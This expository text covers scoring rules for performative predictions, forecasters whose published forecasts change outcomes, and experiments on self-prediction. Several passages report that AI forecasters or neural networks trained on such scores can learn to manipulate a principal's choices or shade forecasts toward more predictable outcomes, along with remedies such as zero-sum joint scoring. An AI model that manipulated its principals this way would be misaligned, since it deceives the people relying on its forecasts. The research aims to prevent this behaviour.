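A simpler response shows where the gain comes from. Suppose f(p) = 0.42 + 0.3p, so that raising the forecast by ten percentage points raises the true probability by three. The only fixed point is 60%. Under the quadratic rule, the forecaster's expected score is the honest expected score at the true probability, minus a penalty for her error:

f(p)² + (1 − f(p))² − 2(p − f(p))².

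| Published forecast | True probability | Score for predictability | Penalty for error | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57% | 0.5098 | 0.0098 | 0.5000 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.5200 | 0 | 0.5200 |
| 67.5% | 62.25% | 0.5300 | 0.0055 | 0.5245 |
| 80% | 66% | 0.5512 | 0.0392 | 0.5120 |

She does best by publishing 67.5%, although she knows that the true probability will then be 62.25%.

An honest forecast of 60% pays her 0.68 if the event happens and 0.28 if it doesn't, so she earns 0.4 more if it happens. If she raises the forecast by a small amount d, she makes the event 0.3d more likely, which is worth 0.12d to her. The error in her forecast costs her an amount proportional to d², which is much smaller. Her expected score changes by 0.12d − 0.8d², which is greatest when d is 0.075.

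### Why the photographer's theorem does not apply

The earlier proof that an optimal declaration is truthful replaces a false declaration with the one that is true for the same strategy. This step works only if the agent can change her declaration without changing her strategy.

The photographer can pair any distribution of actions with any declaration, but the forecaster can have only the pairs (p, f(p)), where f(p) is the true probability once she publishes p. If she publishes 67.5%, the true probability is 62.25%. She would earn 0.5300 instead of 0.5245 if she could publish 62.25% and keep that probability, but publishing 62.25% lowers it to 60.7%.

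The photographer's behaviour also depends on her declaration, since it fixes her rewards. The theorem still holds because she chooses both her declaration and her actions to maximize the same total, so she never has to declare something false to influence herself. Depositors, however, don't care about the forecaster's score, and a false forecast may be the only way to make them do what raises it.

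### How large the error can be

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this problem is not specific to the quadratic rule. For every strictly proper rule and every point strictly between 0 and 1, some public response has that point as its only fixed point and yet makes a different forecast more profitable. Their proof starts from an imaginary public that makes every forecast accurate. Each forecast then earns its honest expected score, and because the score curve is strictly convex, some forecast earns more than the given point. If the public now shifts the probability very slightly from each forecast towards the given point, that point becomes the only accurate forecast, but the other still pays more. For example, with f(p) = 0.06 + 0.9p, the only fixed point is again 60%, but under the quadratic rule announcing certainty earns 0.92 and announcing 60% earns 0.52.

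Such cases are the rule. For a forecast p between 0 and 1 to be the best one, a small change in either direction must leave the expected score unchanged. With two outcomes, this requires

p − f(p) = f′(p) × G′(p)/G″(p),

where G is the honest expected score, G′ is its slope and G″ is the rate at which that slope changes. The slope G′(p) is also the forecaster's stake in the event. At a fixed point the left side is zero, so either the forecast has no influence there or she has no stake. Under the quadratic rule, she has no stake only at 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the response is a smooth random curve, drawn without favouring particular values, the probability of such a coincidence is zero. Forecasts of complete certainty are an exception, because she can't raise a forecast of 100% any further.

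The same equation gives the size of the error, which under the quadratic rule is the slope of the response multiplied by the forecast's distance from 50%. In the example, that is 0.3 × 0.175 = 0.0525, the gap between the forecast of 67.5% and the true probability of 62.25%. No forecast is more than 50 points from the middle, so the error can't exceed 15 points when the slope is between −0.3 and 0.3. The limit under the logarithmic rule is about 7 points. With that rule, the forecaster in the example would publish 66.6%, and the true probability would be 62.0%.

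A principal who wants smaller errors can use a rule that keeps G′/G″ small at every forecast. With two outcomes, he can make this ratio as small as he likes by using a curve whose slope is e^(Kp) for some large K, which makes the ratio 1/K. With K = 30, the forecaster in the example publishes 61.4% and the true probability is 60.4%.

This rule is hardly practical, because the penalty for an error depends enormously on the true probability. With K = 30, the same error costs her about 3.3 million times as much when the true probability is 75% as when it is 25%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with a similar guarantee has this imbalance, and that it grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. They note that an AI system trained on such a rule might forecast well in one range of probabilities and badly in another.

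The rule also always gives the forecaster a reason to make the event more likely. When there are several fixed points, she will choose a forecast near the highest. A principal who fears bank runs can reverse the curve, so that the forecaster always earns more if the bank survives. In the bank example with K = 30, she would then publish a forecast of about 8%, and the true chance of a run would be about 9%. But this requires the principal to know which outcome he prefers.

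With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response of a given strength. The proof constructs a public with the following reaction: when the forecaster misstates the probabilities in a direction that barely affects her score, the public shifts the actual probabilities in a different direction that raises it considerably. This can't happen with two outcomes, because the probabilities can move only up or down, which leaves no separate direction for the public's reaction.

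Oesterheld and colleagues also ran simulations with five outcomes and the quadratic rule. They generated 1,000 random linear responses and found the best forecast for 948 of them; the other runs took too long. The average error, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared errors, was 0.10. Overstating one outcome by seven percentage points and understating another by seven gives an error of about that size. Half of the errors lay between 0.04 and 0.14. The simulations show that the problem isn't confined to specially constructed examples, but the figures are a poor guide to any real public, because the random responses were often strong and always linear.

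In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) found that strictly proper scoring rules fail to deter manipulation in a model with audits and two possible outcomes. Chan also constructed a simple class of rules that does deter it in that model.

### Forecasters who take the response as given

Suppose instead that the forecaster doesn't try to exploit her influence. She treats the probability of the event as fixed and tries only to match it. If she forecasts 67.5%, the true probability is 62.25%, so she revises her forecast downwards. She stops revising only at a fixed point, where her forecast equals the probability it produces. Such a forecast is known in the literature as *performatively stable*, meaning that no other forecast would score better against the outcomes it produces.

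In repeated retraining, a forecaster publishes a number, observes how often the event happens, and publishes that frequency next time. If she starts at 80% in the simple example, her next forecasts are 66%, 61.8% and 60.5%. Retraining converges to the fixed point whenever the slope of the response is strictly between −1 and 1 everywhere. In the bank example, the slope is 1.225 at 60%, so retraining moves away from that point. It ends at 10% if she starts below 60%, and at 90% if she starts above.

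Retraining can also make forecasts alternate without ever settling. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose forecast chance of dying is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without the extra care and a 20% chance with it. A forecast of 90% leads to extra care and 20% mortality, so the next forecast is 20%, which leads to no extra care and 90% mortality. A forecaster who maximizes her score is even worse for these patients. She always publishes exactly 70%, the highest forecast that leaves them without extra care, because their deaths are then easy to predict.

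The photographer's procedure of alternating between plan and declaration eventually stops, because each step raises the same total and she has finitely many plans. Here the public's step may lower the forecaster's score, so the process is not guaranteed to stop.

Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that an AI system trained only to match historical data might behave like the forecaster who takes the response as given. They think such a system is probably safer than one that maximizes its score, because its forecasts would be accurate and it wouldn't choose among fixed points to make the world more predictable. But accuracy doesn't ensure a good result. If the newspaper starts at 65%, retraining leads it to an accurate forecast of 90% and a probable bank run. Oesterheld and colleagues also show that a prediction market's price is close to a fixed point when each trader has little weight, since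 a small trader can't change the outcome much by moving the price.

Another remedy is to stop paying for predictability. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* proposes a penalty equal to an estimate of the squared error alone. If the principal observes n outcomes under the same forecast p, and the event happens in a share s of them, the penalty is

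(s − p)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

The second term removes the part of the gap between s and p that comes from chance. The average penalty is exactly (p − f(p))², which is zero at every fixed point and positive for every other forecast. The penalty works with as few as two outcomes, though individual payments are then very noisy. An intensive care unit that publishes one forecast for many similar patients could use it, but the newspaper couldn't, because it observes the bank only once.

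### Forecasts for each possible decision

A forecaster can sometimes avoid the problem by forecasting the outcome of each possible response. In the pandemic example, she can predict few infections with social distancing and many without it. Both statements are correct whatever the government does. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* shows that this works if the conditions cover every route by which the forecast affects the outcome and nothing else influences both.

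That requirement is demanding. Hudson (2024), in an earlier version of *Joint Scoring Rules*, gives the example of a professor who asks how much he will enjoy lunch at each nearby restaurant. If the forecast for one restaurant is low, he may go there anyway but order something cheap, and so enjoy his lunch less. To remove the forecast's influence, he would have to ask about every dish.

Even with well-chosen conditions, the forecaster can influence which of them occurs. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, describe a broadcaster that has one free slot and asks a forecaster how likely each of two new shows is to attract ten million viewers. Suppose the true chances are 50% for show X and 25% for show Y, as in an example by Othman and Sandholm. The broadcaster will air the show with the higher forecast and pay for that forecast by the quadratic rule. If the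 forecaster is honest, the broadcaster airs X and her expected payment is 0.5. If she says 20% for X and 25% for Y, the broadcaster airs Y and her expected payment is 0.625. Her forecast for Y is accurate, and her false forecast for X is never tested because X doesn't air.

Chen and Kash characterize the proper payments for every way of choosing an action. They find that the forecaster's expected reward can't depend on her forecasts for actions that the principal is certain not to take. These forecasts can never be checked against an outcome, so if they affected her pay, she could raise it by misstating them. So a principal who always takes the action that looks best can't give her a strict incentive to be honest about the others, as Othman and Sandholm had already shown. At most, he can get an honest forecast for the action he takes and avoid rewarding her for lying about the rest.

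The decision scoring rules of the previous section give the forecaster a share in the principal's success. With the share rule for two outcomes, she expects 0.25 if the broadcaster airs X and 0.0625 if it airs Y, so she wants it to air the better show. But to use these rules, the principal must be able to say how much each outcome is worth to him.

Alternatively, the broadcaster can choose at random. Suppose he airs the show with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other show 10% of the time, and divides each payment by the probability he had of choosing that show. The probabilities then cancel, so the forecaster's expected reward is the sum of her expected scores for both shows, whichever one he favours. Honest forecasts earn her 0.5 + 0.625 = 1.125, and forecasting 20% for X lowers this to 0.945.

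The drawback is that the broadcaster sometimes airs the worse show, so its average chance of success falls from 50% to 47.5%. It can choose the worse show less often, but then the rare payments become very large. Hudson also objects that few people could commit to taking a really bad action at random. A hospital could hardly withhold treatment from one patient in a hundred to keep its forecaster honest.

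Boutilier's compensation rule doesn't solve this problem either. It deducts a stake that the expert brings from outside, such as a kickback, whereas here the payment creates the stake. Airing Show Y is worth 0.625 to the forecaster because its true chance of success is 25%, and the broadcaster is trying to learn that chance. If the broadcaster calculated the deduction from the forecaster's report, an honest forecast would always earn her zero on average. If she instead reported 20% for X and 30% for Y, the broadcaster would air Y and she would earn 0.04 on average.

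### Two forecasters in competition

A second forecaster can supply the missing figure. Hudson proposes a joint rule in which the principal asks two or more forecasters about every action. Each receives her own score for the action he takes, minus the average score of the others. With two forecasters, the two amounts sum to zero. If both are honest, each expects zero whichever show the broadcaster airs, so neither can gain by steering the broadcaster to the more predictable show.

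The principal also needs a rule for choosing when the forecasts disagree. In Hudson's main result, the principal judges each action by its most favourable forecast and takes the one that looks best. Suppose the first forecaster gives X a 20% chance and the second gives it 50%. The broadcaster still airs X. The first forecaster scores 0.32 and the second scores 0.5, so the first pays the second 0.18. If the first forecaster instead tries to promote Y by claiming it has a 60% chance, the broadcaster airs Y, but that forecaster scores 0.38 against an honest rival's 0.625 and pays the rival 0.245.

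The two forecasters might both say 20% for X, so that the broadcaster airs Y and neither gains nor loses. But then either of them could say 50%, bring X back on air and win 0.18. In an equilibrium, no forecaster can do better by changing only her own report. Hudson proves that, in every equilibrium, the principal takes the action he most prefers and hears honest forecasts for it. The forecasters also can't gain by colluding, because their scores always add up to zero, whereas the worker and manager at IBM could raise their combined score by colluding.

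With two forecasters, the principal can average their forecasts instead of taking the more favourable one, provided that he ranks uncertain prospects in a standard, consistent way. With three or more, averaging may fail because, if all of them understate how good the best action is, one who switches to an honest forecast may not raise the average enough to change the decision. Hudson also proves that if a rule treats all actions, outcomes and forecasters alike, and ensures both that the best action is chosen and that its forecast is honest, then its payments must be zero-sum. Othman and Sandholm had proved that no symmetric rule can achieve both with a single forecaster.

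The main weakness is the assumption that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. If their information differs, a forecaster prefers the action her rival is most wrong about. Suppose she knows the true chances are 50% for X and 40% for Y, but her rival believes and reports 30% and 10%. If she is honest, the broadcaster airs X and she expects to win 0.08. If she instead reports 20% for X and 40% for Y, the broadcaster airs Y and she expects to win 0.18. She therefore has a new reason to mislead the broadcaster, created by the competition. Hudson calls the assumption the main open theoretical question, but considers it less worrying when both forecasts come from one AI model.

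Hudson tested the method on small neural networks that forecast the results of eight possible actions, each with eight possible outcomes. A simulated principal chose among the actions at random, favouring those that looked better in the forecasts. Training deliberately rewarded the networks for influencing his choice. Networks trained only on their own score became the most accurate about the actions he took, but their forecasts for the full set of actions improved early and then got worse. The principal's utility stopped rising at about the time those forecasts began to worsen. With zero-sum training, both accuracy and utility kept improving.

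One version of this training set a network against an exact copy of itself. Its success isn't surprising, because subtracting an identical score cancels any benefit from influencing the choice. The other version, a harder test, randomly switched off parts of the network to produce two different forecasts, and it performed about as well. When Hudson applied it to networks that had already learned to manipulate the principal, it removed this behavior faster and more completely than training without any reward for influence. Hudson suggests this was because the principal tried a wider range of actions during training.

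## What happens when people are paid to predict themselves

The photographer values a gamble at its average payoff and knows today what she will want tomorrow in any weather. Many people instead dislike risk and expect to work harder, exercise more and finish sooner than they do.

### Shading a forecast to reduce risk

Suppose the photographer must work by day if it is dry, which has a 70% chance, and at night otherwise. She can't change her action, so only her attitude to risk can distort her declaration. If she declares a probability q of working by day, the firm pays her 100(1 − (1 − q)²) dollars if she works by day and 100(1 − q²) dollars if she works at night. This is the quadratic rule, rescaled to pay between $0 and $100.

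If she honestly declares 70%, she receives $91 for day and $51 for night, or $79 on average. If she declares 65%, she receives $87.75 for day and $57.75 for night, or $78.75 on average. The false declaration costs her 25 cents on average but narrows the gap between the two payments from $40 to $30. In a common textbook model of risk aversion, a person values an amount of money at its square root. Such a person does best by declaring about 65%.

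Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012) prove in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion* that, under any smooth, strictly proper rule that treats two outcomes alike, a risk-averse forecaster declares a probability between her true belief and 50%. The more she dislikes risk, the closer she moves to 50%. With three or more outcomes, she declares probabilities that are more alike than her beliefs, but each one doesn't always lie between her belief and an equal share. In one of their examples, a forecaster who believes the chances are 65%, 30% and 5% declares about 35% for the second outcome, which is above the equal share of one third.

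Smaller payments sometimes bring the declared probability closer to what the forecaster believes. In another of their examples, which uses the logarithmic rule, the declared odds are the true odds raised to the power 1/(1 + ab), where a measures the forecaster's dislike of risk and b is the size of the payments. If ab is 1, someone who believes 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, declares odds of 3 to 1, or 75%. With payments a tenth as large, she declares 88%. But the person who values money at its square root, and has no other money, declares 65% whether the most she can win is $100 or $1. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller also note that people in experiments are noticeably risk averse even over small gambles.

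In *Dual Scoring*, Chambers, Healy and Lambert construct a rule that keeps the misstatement as small as the principal likes, provided he knows an upper limit on the forecaster's risk aversion.

The photographer's income from her pictures also matters if she is risk averse, because she then uses the declaration as insurance. If she were risk neutral, she could ignore that income, like the farmer forecasting rain for her crop. The table assumes square-root preferences and a true chance of day of 70%.

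| What her pictures earn | Her best declaration for day |
|---|---|
| $80 by day, nothing at night | 59% |
| Nothing in either case | 65% |
| Nothing by day, $40 at night | 70% |
| Nothing by day, $80 at night | 73% |

In the third row, an honest declaration leaves her with $91 whether she works by day or at night, so she has no risk to reduce and tells the truth. In the last row, she is poorer after working by day, so she overstates the chance that she will work by day in order to be paid more if she does. To correct her declaration, the firm would need to know both her earnings and her attitude to risk.

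### Paying in lottery tickets

One remedy that Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller mention is to pay in chances of winning a fixed prize. Instead of $91 or $51, the photographer receives a 91% or 51% chance of winning $100. If she has no other stake, she can only win or lose, so she wants the highest overall chance of winning. That chance is her expected score divided by 100, so an honest declaration is best however much she dislikes risk. This requires her to take probabilities at face value, and someone who exaggerates small chances may still misreport.

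The remedy can fail when she also cares about the action. Suppose her pictures earn $80 by day and nothing at night, as in the first row of the table. By day, the prize would raise her money from $80 to $180 and its square root from 8.9 to 13.4. At night, it would raise her money from $0 to $100 and its square root from 0 to 10. A lottery ticket is worth more than twice as much to her at night, so she gives night more weight in her declaration. Her best declaration for day is 51%, even further from the truth than the 59% she would declare if the firm paid in cash.

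If daytime work offered a pleasant walk instead of $80, the tickets might work. As long as the walk doesn't change how much she values the prize, a ticket is worth the same to her by day and by night. Her total utility is then her gross utility plus a fixed amount for each percentage point of winning chance. This is Oka and colleagues' model with tickets as the reward, so their theorem applies again. The tickets also distort her choice of action in the same way any other reward for predictability would.

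### When tomorrow's choice differs from today's plan

Risk aversion distorts an agent's declaration when she knows what she will do. People also mispredict their own actions, often because of *present bias*, the tendency to give extra weight to immediate costs and pleasures. An agent who misjudges the odds of each kind of weather still does what she planned for whichever kind occurs, but a present-biased agent may abandon her plan.

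Suppose a woman is estimating how likely she is to go to the gym tomorrow. She has a 60% chance of feeling fresh, a 30% chance of feeling tired and a 10% chance of being ill. She will go if she feels fresh and can't go if she is ill. Today she thinks going when tired would be well worth the effort. But if she is tired tomorrow, the effort will seem greater, and she will need an extra reward of 1.7 to go.

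If she is unaware of her present bias, which economists call being naive, she declares a 90% chance of going. The unscaled quadratic rule then pays her 0.98 for going and −0.62 for staying at home. The difference of 1.6 isn't quite enough to make her go when she is tired, so her true chance of going is 60%.

A sophisticated person knows about her present bias and can use the declaration to influence herself. If she declares just over 92.5%, the rewards differ by slightly more than 1.7, so she will go even when tired. Her true chance of going is then 90%, and the small error in her declaration costs her only about 0.001. Her best declaration is therefore false, even though the rule is strictly proper. Like the newspaper that publishes an inaccurate forecast to change what depositors do, she makes a false declaration to change what she does tomorrow. The proof of Oka and colleagues doesn't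 cover her because it assumes her preferences are the same on both days.

If the firm raised all the payments by 7%, declaring 90% would be enough to make either woman go when tired. Both would then declare 90% and be right. An accurate paid forecast therefore doesn't show that someone knew what she would have done without the payment. To measure self-knowledge, researchers must keep the payment from changing behaviour or be able to detect when it does.

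### Gym visits

In *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance* (2014), Acland and Levy avoided paying people for accurate predictions. They noted that any payment for an honest prediction would also change the behaviour people were predicting, and that this problem had no accepted solution. They recruited 120 students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley who said they did not regularly go to a gym, and analysed data from 111 of them.

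Participants considered coupons that would pay them $1, $2, $3, $5 or $7 for each day they went to the gym in a particular week. They chose between each coupon and various fixed sums of money, which showed how much they valued it. They also predicted, without payment, how often they would go if they held each coupon. Acland and Levy later unexpectedly gave each participant one of the coupons and counted visits from card swipes at the gym entrance.

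| Coupon, per visit | Extra visits predicted in the week | Extra visits made |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| $2 | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| $3 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| $5 | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| $7 | 3.7 | 2.4 |

The coupons raised attendance, even at $1 a visit, which supports the premise that people change what they do in response to a reward. Only about a fifth of the participants received each type of coupon, so the individual figures are imprecise. Some people may also have swiped their cards and left without exercising.

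The predictions cast doubt on the premise that people know what they will choose. Participants predicted 2.5 to 5.5 times as many visits as they made. When they predicted the same weeks again a month later, they still overestimated by a factor of two to four. They also overestimated how much the coupons would change their behaviour. The sums they chose over the coupons implied slightly fewer visits than their direct predictions. They therefore don't seem to have valued the coupons as a way to make themselves exercise, though people aware of their own present bias might well have.

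Acland and Levy also reported that an earlier payment of $100 for a month of regular visits had created a short-lived exercise habit. *Comment on “Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance”* traces that result to errors in the reported estimates and finds no habit when they are corrected. The criticism does not apply to the participants' overestimates of their attendance.

### Unpleasant tasks

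Other researchers pay for accuracy but try to keep the payment too small to matter. *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) followed 100 participants for seven weeks. At various wages, participants chose how many tedious transcription tasks to do immediately and how many to do on later dates. They chose 10–12% fewer when the work was immediate. Augenblick and Rabin estimate that participants gave later costs and benefits about 83% of the weight they gave immediate ones, on top of any ordinary discounting.

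Participants also predicted their future choices, and mostly failed to foresee the change. They understood only an estimated 9–18% of their present bias, according to the version of the abstract on Rabin's website. So someone who would choose ten fewer tasks when the day came would expect to choose only one or two fewer.

The payment for accuracy could have led people to do the number of tasks they had predicted, especially since Augenblick and Rabin reminded them of their predictions before they chose. They checked whether the size of the bonus mattered, and according to Fedyk (2016), in *Asymmetric Naïveté*, it made no substantial difference to predictions or choices. This is evidence against such an effect, but it isn't conclusive, because comparing bonus sizes can't detect an effect that even the smallest bonus is enough to produce. Any such effect would have hidden some misprediction,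 though, by bringing people's work closer to their predictions.

Fedyk tested this more directly in a similar four-week experiment, which 198 people completed. Participants watched characters appear on a screen and pressed a key at every asterisk, in one-minute rounds that paid between $0.10 and $0.30. They chose about 30 rounds per session when they decided ahead of time and about 26.5 when they had to start at once.

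Fedyk randomly offered participants either no accuracy bonus or a bonus of $0.10 to $0.40. They earned it only if their prediction exactly matched their later choice and the computer then selected that choice for them to carry out. The 72 people who could earn a bonus for predicting themselves expected to choose 0.40 fewer rounds when the work became immediate, and the 66 who predicted themselves without a bonus expected to choose 0.65 fewer. Neither figure differed significantly from zero, so people were largely unaware of their present bias with or without the bonus.

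This comparison shows that the bonus didn't noticeably change what people predicted, but not whether it changed how much they worked. Even a small bonus could do that. Suppose someone would work one more round if the wage rose by one cent per round. If she works three rounds more than she would like, the extra effort outweighs the extra wages by only 4.5 cents, so a 10-cent bonus would be enough to make her match her prediction. But she would have to remember it, and Fedyk gave no reminders.

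People judged others more realistically than themselves. Participants expected others to choose about 1.4 fewer rounds when the work was immediate, while the actual drop was about 3.5. Fedyk also surveyed 57 accounting students, without paying them, about when they would submit their choice of a company to study. On average, students expected to submit 22 days before the deadline and their classmates to submit 9 days before. The actual average was 7 days. A principal who wants only an accurate forecast might therefore do better to pay a classmate, who has little control over when the student submits.

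A more recent experiment found greater self-knowledge. Cerrone and colleagues (2026) recruited 138 people online for three days of transcription work. Their main analysis covered 80 of them, excluding people who dropped out, had missing data, gave the same answers throughout or often chose inconsistently. These 80 chose 4.2 more tasks for future days than for the present day, a difference of about 14%, and predicted a difference of 3.1. The gap between 4.2 and 3.1 was not statistically significant.

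Cerrone and colleagues chose a small accuracy payment because they thought a large one would let sophisticated participants use their predictions to commit themselves, while a very small one might lead to careless answers. Participants chose between 3 and 13 bundles of tasks. The researchers picked one of each participant's 15 predictions at random and paid 20 pence if it was within two bundles of the later choice. About 87% of predictions were that close, so the payment gave people little reason to be precise. Since everyone was offered the same payment, the experiment can't show whether it changed how much they worked.

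In these experiments on tedious work, participants predicted how much work they would do, rather than giving a probability for each possible amount. A bonus for an exact match also isn't a strictly proper rule, because it rewards someone for naming the most likely number and gives her no reason to report how uncertain she is. The experiments therefore test whether people have the self-knowledge that the theory assumes, not the theorem about strictly proper rules.

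### The effect of being asked

Making a prediction can change behaviour even without payment. Sherman (1980), in *On the Self-Erasing Nature of Errors of Prediction*, asked people in Bloomington, Indiana, whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society. About 48% predicted that they would. When someone later made the request, 31% agreed, compared with 4% of people who had not made a prediction. The forecasts greatly overestimated how many people would have agreed without first making a prediction, but making them brought people's behaviour closer to what they had forecast.

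Later estimates of this effect are much smaller. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2016) combined 116 published tests and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations, which would raise the share of people who do something from 50% to about 60%. The effect was larger among students and for easy or socially desirable behaviour. *The Question–Behavior Effect* (Rodrigues and colleagues, 2015) found an average of only 0.09 for health behaviour, which would raise the share from 50% to about 54%. It also found signs of publication bias. Studies with no effect may have gone unpublished, so the true figure could be even lower.

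A firm that introduces paid declarations could therefore attribute an effect to the payment when it came from asking people to declare. To separate the two effects, the firm would need one group that makes declarations for pay, another that makes them without pay, and a third that makes none. Fedyk's design comes close because it includes people who predicted their own actions with and without a bonus, and others who predicted only other people's actions.

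### Electricity customers who declare their own use

An electricity supplier could ask each household to declare tomorrow's consumption and penalize the squared error, so that a risk-neutral household declares its expected consumption. But suppliers also pay households to use less when supply is short. To measure a reduction, they need a *baseline*, an estimate of what the household would otherwise have used. If the household's declaration serves as the baseline, the household has a reason to inflate it.

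Suppose a household expects to use 10 kilowatt-hours on a normal evening. On one evening in ten, chosen at random after the household declares its expected use, the supplier asks it to use less and pays 20 cents for each kilowatt-hour below the declared amount. Without an accuracy penalty, a household that declares 15 instead of 10 collects an extra dollar on such an evening even if it uses its normal 10, and it could collect more by declaring more.

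Suppose that on evenings when the supplier doesn't ask for a reduction, it charges the household 5 cents times the squared error in kilowatt-hours. If the household overstates its use by d, then on average it gains 2d cents from the payments for reductions and loses 4.5d² cents in penalties, so it does best to overstate by about 0.2 kilowatt-hours. The penalty works well here because the supplier rarely asks for reductions. If it asked on half of all evenings, the household would gain 10d cents and lose only 2.5d² cents, so it would declare 12 kilowatt-hours instead of 10.

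Simulations suggest that paid forecasts could help suppliers. *A Scoring Rule-Based Mechanism for Aggregate Demand Prediction in the Smart Grid* (Rose, Rogers and Gerding, 2012) simulates a company that buys electricity for many homes. The company pays the homes for estimates that take effort to produce, and funds the payments from what it saves by using them instead of its own prior information. The scheme achieves up to 77% of the social welfare that the homes would produce if they all cooperated. Tests on data from Chubu Electric Power, a Japanese utility, also suggest that discounts for accurately predicting shifts in demand can reduce peak consumption.

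These results come from simulation and recorded data, not from field trials in which households received the payments. They show what a scheme could save if customers behaved as modeled. A real household might overestimate how much it will cut back, as the gym participants overestimated their exercise. The supplier would then have too little power on the evenings when it most needed the reduction.
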